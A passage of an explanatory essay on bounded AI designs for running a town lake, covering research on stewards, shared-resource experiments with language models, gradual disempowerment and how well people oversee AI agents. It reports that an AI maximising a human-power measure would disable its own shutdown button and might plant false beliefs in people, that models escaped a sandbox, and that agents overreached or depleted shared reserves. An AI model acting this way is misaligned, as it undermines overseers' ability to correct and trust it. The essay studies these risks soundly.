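A steward could also protect people's ability to pursue their own goals. Jobst Heitzig, who co-designed the agent that aims for an acceptable expected result, and Ram Potham develop an objective for this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how well each person could reach them, without trying to guess what anyone actually wants.

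Let C be a person's chance of reaching a particular goal, discounted for delay. Adding up over all the possible goals, the person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C².

A resident who can be sure of fishing, swimming, sailing or drinking the water, whichever she chooses, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each goal has only an even chance of success, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is log₂ 1 = 0. Because the probability of success, C, is squared, two reliable options give her more power than four with even odds.

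The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours the weakest:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose two residents have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. Then P is 0. If the AI takes away one resident's last bit, P falls below 0, however much power the other gains.

That protection weakens as the town grows, because many small gains can outweigh one person's loss. Heitzig and Potham prove a result which implies that protecting a single resident's last bit against gains to 4,999 neighbours who also start with 1 bit requires a ξ of about 12.3. The full objective adds up P over time and over uncertain futures, again with extra weight on the worst cases.

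The designers could use this measure as a floor by forbidding the AI to let people's long-term power fall while it does some other job. That would be tending, though Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI might have no available action that satisfies such a rule. They mainly analyse an AI that steers by trying to raise the measure, with some randomness in its choices so that it doesn't push a flawed formula to extremes.

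Some of its predicted behaviour is attractive. In one example, a person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time and the AI can ask for confirmation before it acts. Asking once raises the discounted chance that the person gets what they wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again lowers it slightly. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained an AI in a small grid game where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

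Other predictions are worrying. The AI usually lets people pause it, unless it expects them to do so too often or thinks they depend on it too much. But in most versions of the model it disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help, and this breaks the first condition of corrigibility. To make cooperation easier, it might also give people false beliefs about each other, for example by telling every fishing company that the others are keeping to their quotas. And it could gain more power than the people it helps by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to try to break the approach, which has not yet been tested with real people.

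### The over-zealous steward

A modest target can still lead to drastic action. Suppose a powerful AI steward has to hold a lake's fish stock at exactly 500 tonnes. The stock grows by 100 tonnes a year, so the catch must be exactly 100 tonnes, and the steward must correct any error caused by herons, storms or unreported catches. It could prevent many of these errors by fencing off the lake.

The steward's gain from a fence depends on the width of the range. Suppose it aims for a stock of 500 tonnes each year, and chance events make the stock vary with a standard deviation of 30 tonnes without the fence and 15 tonnes with it.

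| Acceptable range | Chance of leaving it without a fence | Chance with a fence |
|---|---|---|
| 490 to 510 tonnes | 74% | 50% |
| 400 to 600 tonnes | 0.09% | Almost zero |

With the wider range, even a small penalty for building things would deter the steward from building the fence. Without a penalty, it would still build it to remove the last 0.09 per cent, which is the same problem that homeostatic goals have.

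Viability theory doesn't remove this incentive, because giving a steward more options never shrinks its kernel. If the lake steward could add 20 tonnes of young fish a year from a hatchery, the kernel would start at 200 tonnes instead of 300. A hatchery is fairly harmless, but control of the boats, rivers and farms could also help keep the lake within its limits in a bad year. A steward that aims to make sure conditions stay within limits therefore has some reason to seek power.

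Tang's cap on resources would prevent the fence if it cost more than the steward was allowed to spend. The town could also make human use one of the conditions, as it did with the minimum catch of 84 tonnes, but the steward could meet that minimum by sending its own boats out behind the fence. Heitzig and Potham's measure deals with this more directly, because it counts residents who can no longer fish, swim or sail as having lost power, even if somebody delivers fish to their doors. However, a steward that uses this measure may disable its own destroy button.

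### Choosing limits that fit together

Somebody has to decide which conditions matter and how far each may vary. Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp, in *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*, stress that this can't be settled by evidence alone, because the limits reflect what people are willing to accept. But mathematics can be used to check whether a set of limits is consistent.

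They study a fishery with a minimum stock and a minimum catch. The two limits are compatible only if the minimum stock grows each year by at least the minimum catch. The town's limits are not compatible, because its minimum stock of 200 tonnes grows by 64 tonnes a year and its minimum catch is 84. If the stock fell to 200 tonnes, the council would have to break one of the limits. It can avoid this conflict by raising the minimum stock to 300 tonnes or lowering the minimum catch to 64. If the minimum catch were 110 tonnes, the kernel would be empty, because no stock in this lake grows by more than 100 tonnes a year.

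Eisenack and colleagues also show that a manager who looks only at the fish can fail to protect them. In their model, scientists recommend a catch equal to the stock's growth, and fishing companies then bargain for more. Whenever the recommendation is low enough to restrict the companies, they catch more than it allows, so the stock shrinks even though the scientists' estimates are perfect. A steward for the lake would need to predict the companies' behaviour as well as the fish's.

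A simpler rule does better in the same model. It raises the recommendation when the stock is growing and lowers it when the stock is shrinking. It stops fishing altogether if an established fishery's stock is shrinking and its catch is below the minimum. The manager needs to know only whether the stock is rising or falling, whether the catch is large enough and whether the recommendation is restricting anyone. Managing a lake may therefore take much less intelligence than people fear, although the model ignores the cost of changing quotas quickly.

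Tang wants the community to choose the limits, and can point to a precedent. Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to discuss how to deal with fraudulent advertisements that used faked videos of famous people, and 447 citizens then met online at 44 tables. Their proposals won more than 85 per cent support across party lines, and changes to the law followed within months. This is good evidence that ordinary people can agree on rules for a disputed subject. But setting safe ranges for a lake also requires a sound model of the lake, and people can't produce one by voting.

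### Rivals and enforcement

Stewards can each have sensible limits that are impossible to meet together. Suppose a river carries 100 units of water a day. The lake steward needs 60 to keep the fish alive, and the farm steward needs 50 to keep the crops alive. Either could succeed alone, but no division of the water satisfies both. Federation gives them a way to negotiate and subsidiarity determines who should try first, but people still have to decide whose limits to relax.

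Deliberate expansion is a harder problem. One reader told Tang that a group of AIs with unbounded aims would have a huge advantage over AIs with modest ones, much as the most ambitious people tend to have the most impact. Another commenter, Plex, expected powerful AIs to drift towards long-range goals unless strong guarantees covered every successor they built. Separate AIs might also agree to pursue a blend of their goals, in effect merging, without including people in the agreement.

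Tang replied that limits on scope, budget and speed keep greater ability from turning into open-ended optimisation. In cancer research, for example, one kami might simulate proteins and another share knowledge between laboratories, with neither having the goal of curing cancer. As with Drexler's services, whoever combined the two kami could still pursue that larger goal. Tang also accepted that ambitious AIs could win in a world where attack is easier than defence. Tang's answer is to make defence easier, so that cooperation becomes the better strategy, but nobody has yet shown how to do this against AIs much more capable than the defenders.

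The four engineered limits also need an enforcer. An expiry date works only if somebody can switch the steward off, and an AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective might prevent that. A spending cap fails if the steward can open another account. Tang proposes strict sandboxes with the fewest possible permissions, rules that software can check, and a registry that links each AI agent to a real person. Developers already use sandboxes, though a single set-up mistake let Anthropic's models out of theirs. Taiwan's identity checks for social media advertisers are an early version of the registry, but they don't cover autonomous AI.

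When a reader objected that the plan assumed AI was already mostly aligned, Tang distinguished between making one AI loyal and keeping many loyal AIs from fighting. The 6-Pack addresses the second problem. It may still make a disloyal steward's failures easier to notice and reverse, but it can't by itself make a capable steward obey its limits.

The people in charge may also expand a steward's role. If the lake steward does well, the town may vote to give it control of the river, then the farms, then the roads. Each vote would satisfy the requirement for fresh democratic authority, but after enough of them one AI would run the whole valley.

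## Whether limited aims protect the environment an AI depends on

An AI can keep to its budget and never seek power, but still ruin what it uses. The danger depends on which part of its surroundings is at risk. The AI needs resources such as electricity, computers and, at the lake, fish. People need clean water, food and somewhere to sail, and the AI may need none of these. People also rely on institutions such as the council, the courts and the local newspaper to find out what is happening and act on it.

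An open-ended optimiser that looks far enough ahead has a reason to protect the resources it needs, because running out would lower its future score. It has no such reason to protect the drinking water. If the objective left the water out, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that it would end up at its lowest possible level. The optimiser has a reason to look after the council only while it needs someone to enforce its contracts.

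An AI with a limited aim has much less reason to seize other people's resources, but it may also have no reason to conserve its own. If the lake AI's job ends in October, keeping fish alive until November doesn't raise its score.

### What a patient owner leaves in the lake

As in the steward example, a stock of x tonnes in the town's lake grows each year by

F(x) = 0.4x(1 − x/1,000).

This pattern is called logistic growth. The stock grows slowly when it is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is large, because the fish compete for food. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year when the stock is 500 tonnes, half the lake's capacity, so 100 tonnes is the largest catch the boats can take every year indefinitely.

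Suppose a single owner controls all the fishing, pays nothing to catch fish and sells every tonne at the same price. The owner wants the highest total income, discounted at 5 per cent a year, so one tonne now is worth as much as 1.05 tonnes next year. An extra tonne left in the lake adds 0.4(1 − x/500) tonnes to the year's growth. The owner should leave it there if it adds more than 0.05 tonnes, and catch it if it adds less. For a discount rate δ, the best stock is therefore

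x = 500(1 − δ/0.4).

| Discount rate | Stock the owner keeps | Catch each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 5% | 437.5 tonnes | 98.4 tonnes |
| 20% | 250 tonnes | 75 tonnes |
| 30% | 125 tonnes | 43.8 tonnes |
| 40% or more | None | None, once the lake is empty |

Starting from a full lake, the owner who discounts at 5 per cent takes 562.5 tonnes at once and 98.4 tonnes every year after that. This catch has a present value of about 2,530 tonnes, compared with 1,000 from emptying the lake immediately. At a discount rate of 40 per cent, the owner empties the lake, because even the last few fish multiply too slowly to be worth leaving. Fishing costs would lead the owner to leave more fish, since scarce fish are harder to find.

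The risk of losing a fishing licence can make an owner act impatiently, even one with no preference for early income. If that risk is 29 per cent a year, next year's fish count for only 71 per cent as much as this year's, which has the same effect as a discount rate of about 40 per cent. Expiry dates and frequent replacement limit what a bounded AI can do, but they also give it less reason to leave any fish for its successor if its objective counts only its own catches.

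### Why several users may empty it sooner

Now suppose ten companies share a stock of 500 tonnes of fish and each takes 10 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, one company's future catches are worth 10/0.05 = 200 tonnes today, so it would gain by taking all 500 tonnes at once if its boats could. A sole owner would not take the whole stock, because it would give up future catches worth 2,000 tonnes.

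If n companies divide the growth equally, each would gain by taking the whole stock whenever its discount rate is above F(x)/(nx). For this lake, that threshold is below 40/n per cent at any stock size, so it is below 20 per cent for two companies and below 4 per cent for ten. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a sole owner would keep 437.5 tonnes, but each of ten companies would gain by taking the whole stock, whatever its size. Each company also risks another taking the fish first.

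The fish stock can collapse without any such grab. Suppose twelve AIs each have the modest goal of landing exactly 10 tonnes a year. Their combined catch of 120 tonnes is more than the lake can replace in any year. From 500 tonnes, the stock falls to 395 after five years and 64 after thirteen. In the fourteenth year there are too few fish for all twelve to reach their targets. Until then, each AI has done what its designers asked and has had only a small impact of its own, so an impact penalty can miss small impacts that add up.

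### Four households and a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested whether language models would preserve an electricity reserve that refills in the same way as the fish stock. In each run, four copies of one model each managed a household for 24 rounds. A household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it could do without. It had its own battery and could also draw on the shared reserve, which held up to 60 kWh and started half full. It bought whatever it still lacked from the grid at a high price.

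Each model's task was to keep its own household supplied throughout the run. The instructions included a warning that draining the reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone, but no request to cooperate or preserve it. The models could not communicate or see what the others took, and they were not told how many rounds remained.

Beyond what they generated, the four households needed 11 kWh a night between them. In the main experiment, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. They measured the reserve gap, the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of half full, the level at which it refills fastest. A gap of 0 means that it never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was always empty. These are averages over ten runs:

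| Model | Refills up to 13.75 kWh | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet the demand and overdrew it when it couldn't. The shortages were small enough that, even at the slowest refill rate, the households could have kept roughly within the limit if each had given up about half a kilowatt-hour a night. Instead, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 21 per cent more than the reserve could replace at its fastest. The reserve ran practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. The households that drained it then had to pay for electricity from the grid, with at least 93 per cent of the electricity they bought coming in the second half.

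When the researchers restored a fast refill rate and raised demand to keep scarcity the same, the gaps grew to between 0.63 and 0.72, so slow refilling was not the cause.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what optimisers would do in the same situation. In one calculation, a planner chose a single policy for all four households to give the group the best service over time. In the other, each household maximised only its own service. When each round counted for 95 per cent as much as the one before, the reserve gap was 0 in both calculations. At 90 per cent, the planner still preserved the reserve, but the selfish households drained it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two shortages. The language models' results were close to those of selfish optimisers for whom each round counted for 90 to 92 per cent as much as the one before.

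Far-sighted selfish optimisers would therefore have looked after this reserve better than the models did. They also did better than the ten fishing companies, probably because no household could request more electricity than it needed that night, while a company that can sell every fish has a reason to take them all. Agents with limited needs that also planned far ahead would have protected the reserve best in this experiment.

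### Does a short horizon make an AI safer?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a short planning horizon, which some developers favour because it discourages long-term schemes, can restrain each agent while letting a group of them do long-term damage. With a longer horizon, an AI that needs the reserve for the next 20 years has a reason to conserve it, but also a reason to control it and keep other users away. Designers can avoid choosing between the two by setting a long-term limit outside the AI. If the council caps the total catch at 90 tonnes a year, short-sighted AIs can divide it between them without causing a healthy stock to collapse. Somebody then has to set the cap correctly and make sure that the AIs obey it.

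The experiment is weaker evidence about short horizons than the comparison with optimisers suggests. Nobody had trained these models to be short-sighted, and they were instructed to keep the supply going until the run ended. They may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate. When the models had more time to reason, Gemini's gap in the worst shortage fell from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests poor planning was much of its problem. GPT's and Grok's gaps did not improve. In BioBlue, Claude 3.5 Haiku overharvested a renewable stock even though it had no rivals.

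The test also used only one set of instructions, and each group used a single model. Two of the three models were small, cheap versions. Most importantly, the test banned communication, which people usually rely on to solve such problems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues found that communities can preserve shared resources by monitoring their use and applying penalties that rise with repeated offences.

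### Letting the agents talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already studied groups that could talk. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in secret, see what everyone took and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tonnes. From a full lake, each agent can safely take 10 tonnes a month.

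Other versions of the simulation used a pasture and a polluted river. Across all three versions, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent, but the agents' agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

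These models are now old, and some of them could already survive the easiest version of the game. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the fishery, with three runs for each original model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted 12 months every time, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but when its instructions stated how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, it survived the year with the highest possible catch. This prompt is meant to elicit reasoning about what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also supplies the result of the calculation, so the improvement may owe little to moral reasoning.

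The wording of the task mattered too. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish piles up, but kept the mathematics equivalent. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, three survived every run with fish and eight did so with rubbish. Some groups discussed taking turns to clear the rubbish, which they never did with fishing. A model's success with one resource is therefore a poor guide to how it would manage another, even one that follows the same equations.

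Mixed groups did well only if most members were careful. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 persuaded one GPT-4o-mini to cut its catch, and the group lasted the year. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini and three of DeepSeek-V3, the group lasted the year in only one run in three. One DeepSeek-V3 among four copies of GPT-4o-mini could do almost nothing, because the agents could not speak until after the first harvest, and by then the fish were nearly gone.

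### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm let GovSim agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The agents were then subject to the laws that passed. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if neither its catch nor its savings could cover this. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in each condition.

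When fish were plentiful, 52.5 per cent of communities without laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75 per cent of communities with laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm allowed for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, the share was zero without laws and 2.5 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

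Giving each community a treasury of 100 units at the start raised survival in the shrinking lake to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven surviving communities kept all five members. Letting the models reason for longer raised survival by the same amount, but all eleven of those communities survived by removing members. So communities could use laws to share existing savings, but not to feed everyone from a lake that produced too little.

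The agents' votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. Rehm tested a law that expelled a member, varying only when it took effect. It won 8 per cent of votes when it took effect at once and the ballot named the agent to be expelled, and 55 per cent when it would expel someone only in a future crisis and the ballot named nobody. Many voters who approved the delayed version had described the expulsion in their own words, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. An institution made up of such agents can follow its procedures faithfully and still decide very differently on the same measure.

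### Larger groups

A lake with five users is small compared with a network that thousands of AI assistants share. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models write strategies as programs, with instructions to make some strategies selfish and have others put the group first. In one game, the programs shared a renewable resource for 20 rounds, each choosing restrained or intensive harvesting in every round. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more than they did.

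When the programs played in groups of four, these populations settled at 91 per cent efficiency, where 0 per cent is the worst possible total harvest and 100 per cent is the best. In groups of 64, efficiency was 15 per cent, and only 19 per cent of users still had group-minded assistants. A careful group of four visibly prospers, so others copy it. In a group of 64, one user's restraint makes little difference, and the selfish members earn more than the careful ones.

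Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, seem to have found the opposite. In their game, six players pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. When the whole population was one group of six, copying higher earners favoured the model that paid least. In a population of 30, it favoured the model that paid exactly its fair share, provided the risk of disaster was moderate or high. But the 30 still played in groups of six, and a larger population gives careful groups more chances to outperform careless ones. Willis and colleagues instead increased the number of users sharing each resource, which reduces the effect of each user's restraint. The fishery at a town lake is closer to their case.

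Huynh and colleagues also give a reason to distrust good results from identical agents. Four of their five models kept paying into the fund even when there was no risk of disaster and the money was lost. Such models may look cooperative because they habitually divide a target equally. In mixed groups, one player who stopped paying in the last round often made the group fail when the others paid exactly their fair share. A habit of equal sharing would protect the lake only while the shares added up to a safe catch and everyone kept to them.

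### When institutions wear away

Protecting the environment an AI depends on does not ensure that people stay in control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power, which they call gradual disempowerment. People now have influence partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can pay less attention to what people want.

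The town by the lake might first use an AI to draft fishing quotas, because its drafts are better than the clerk's. Fishing companies then replace their crews with AIs, and the newspaper replaces its reporter. Ten years later, the council approves quotas that no councillor can assess, few residents make a living from the lake, and the companies pay most of the town's taxes. Every AI has kept to its task and budget, and the fish may be thriving. But if residents want to reopen part of the lake for swimming, they have little left to bargain with.

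The change could begin well before AI replaces people completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win work through efficiency while their output drifts from what their human members value, competition will spread that drift to everyone else.

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes that this would disempower everyone. People who lose their wages may still own companies and land, and AI can invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money would still choose what to watch. Above all, only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would see their own loss of control coming and have a strong reason to prevent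 it.

The essay concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on AI having faulty goals or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. Its author guesses that humans losing all their power while AI is reliably aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for the residents of the lake, who own few shares and run no AI companies. The remedies also depend on the institutions in question. Property is worth something only while courts protect it, and taxes on AI help residents only if the government still has a reason to spend the money on them.

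The critic also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a gradual change gives people time to study it and respond with the help of better AI. That works if the damage is easy to see and reverse. A fish stock can recover from 200 tonnes if the boats stop fishing in time, but a town that has lost its reporters and experienced officials may not notice when it needs to act.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, job losses weaken politics, which leads to further job losses, and hardly anyone fights back. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used, and the mere expectation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict. Jedlička claims only that steady decline is not the only possible future, not that resistance would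 succeed. At the lake, resistance would be most effective early, while the crews can still strike and the councillors still understand the quotas.

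## What each design requires of human overseers

Councillors can't oversee an AI that sets fishing quotas if they no longer understand the quotas, even if the AI's aims are modest. The AI's design determines what they need to understand and how quickly they need to act on it.

| Design | What people supply beforehand | What they judge during use | How fast | If they are wrong or absent | If they mean harm |
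|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of plans, a score and the fraction q | Whether the distribution still suits the lake | Before each new draw | Bad plans in the distribution become up to 1/q times as likely, and the risk grows with every draw | They can fill the distribution with harmful plans |
| Impact penalty | A baseline, a measure of change and a penalty weight | Whether the AI does too much or too little | Between tasks, or sooner if damage spreads | Too low a weight permits damage, and too high a weight stops useful work | They can set the weight to zero |
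| Corrigible agent | A rule for whose orders count, and training to accept them | Which plans to approve, and when to stop or correct the AI | Before the harm becomes irreversible | The AI may follow a bad order, or continue with a mistake | It lets them remove its safeguards |
| AI services | A task, budget and end date for each service | Which plan to choose, and whether the combined results are good | At each stage, perhaps once a season | A bad plan can get through every stage | They can combine harmless services into a dangerous agent |
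| Tool or predictor | Good data and, for a guardrail, a definition of harm and a threshold | Whether the advice is sound | As fast as the decision requires | They may act on bad advice, but if they are absent nothing happens | They can use accurate advice to plan harm |
| Steward | A range for each condition, a cap on resources and an expiry date | Whether the ranges still suit the lake and the town | Over months, or within hours in an emergency | It keeps the lake in the wrong condition until its term ends | They can choose ranges that benefit only themselves |

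The quantilizer, the impact penalty and the steward require most of the human effort before the AI starts, for specification. The corrigible agent and the tool require most of it for continuous review, and services require a good deal of both specification and review.

A mistake in the specification affects everything the AI does afterwards. If a clerk enters the lake's nitrate limit as 500 milligrams a litre instead of 50, the steward will let the water become undrinkable and report that every condition is within its range. If a warden approves each pump setting instead, a mistake affects only that setting. But an AI that adjusts the pumps every ten minutes needs 144 approvals a day. At a minute each, they would take the warden nearly two and a half hours, spread across the day and night.

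Designers can replace some human review with rules set in advance. The guardrail in Scientist AI, for example, needs a definition of harm and a threshold, but then nobody has to read every answer before its release. People don't always decide in advance when they can, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

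The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action, and about 15 points less than the automated reviewer. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A "never" rule on spending, sending or deleting would also have blocked actions that the task required, which may be why so few people chose firm rules. The four categories were probably too broad, but writing rules for narrower ones would have taken more work.

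### Misuse by the person in charge

A limit on an AI's aims restricts what the AI does beyond its instructions, so it does not protect against harmful instructions. Suppose the chair of the council owns a fishing company and orders the lake AI to make a rival's fishing ground unusable by October, for at most £5,000. The goal is finite, the deadline is close, and the AI has little reason to seek power.

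Other limits help only if the chair can't change them. An impact penalty would strongly discourage an AI from polluting the water, unless the chair also sets the penalty's weight. A corrigible AI could refuse the order, but it would then have to let the chair retrain it to obey, a case of Nayebi's proof that an AI can be corrigible without being beneficial. A tool AI wouldn't pollute the water itself, but it could give the chair accurate instructions for doing so.

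Preventing misuse therefore requires dividing control between people. The town could let the chair give daily orders but require a council vote to change the penalty weight, the spending cap or the AI's training. An outside auditor could keep a copy of every order. Bounded designs make this easier because one person can give the instructions while others control the limits. The arrangement still fails if the whole council wants to ruin the rival, or if nobody reads the auditor's copy.

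### How closely people watch their agents

Coding agents provide the best evidence on whether people carry out the review these designs require. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, so they seem to give a plan much more thought than a single command. This favours Drexler's arrangement, in which the council chooses between written plans.

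People check less as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports earlier figures from Anthropic showing that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), so some had moved from approving every step to intervening when something looked wrong.

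Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without looking closely. The figure was similar, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully read the agent's code. It was higher among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70 per cent) than among those who didn't (43 per cent). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more problems. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may well overstate how much they check.

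Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

Developers who treat approvals as a record of what people want will misjudge those people's preferences. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If a town built a quantilizer's trusted distribution from plans that its wardens had approved, the distribution might include many plans that no warden had read.

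### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Anthropic tested how well people notice danger by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default on most of its individual and team plans.

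Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. The decline over a session is still a bad sign for any design that relies on human approval all day. If a classifier does the reviewing instead, the human task becomes specification again, because somebody has to define what the classifier should block.

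Mistakes are harder to catch when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. The programmers had been told that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there were results. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases they missed.

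A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from just six people. If it holds up, overseers of a reliable AI could have trouble catching its mistakes, because the mistakes are far apart and alertness would fade between them.

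Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestions, and several researchers have measured it in doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group named the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using such systems and evaluating their answers.

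Expertise helps overseers catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

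Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent) and from wrong to right in 29. Having to answer first may have protected them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Effects tended to be strongest among paid online workers with no stake in the result. A fisheries scientist who lives by the lake might therefore review the AI's quotas quite well, at least for the first few hours.

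Better interfaces can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw advice from a model that was wrong in half the cases. Some also saw how accurate the model usually was, along with a traffic light showing how three other models rated each answer. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the traffic light also relies on models, so it would mislead physicians if all the models made the same mistake.

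People who use AI for a long time may also lose the skills they need to review its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest rotating overseers and having them keep practising the work they supervise. At the lake, the warden might set the quota without help every few years and compare it with the AI's.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health, and the AI then chooses a treatment. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI issues the prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that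 this check is weekly, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports a monthly check of at least 10 per cent.

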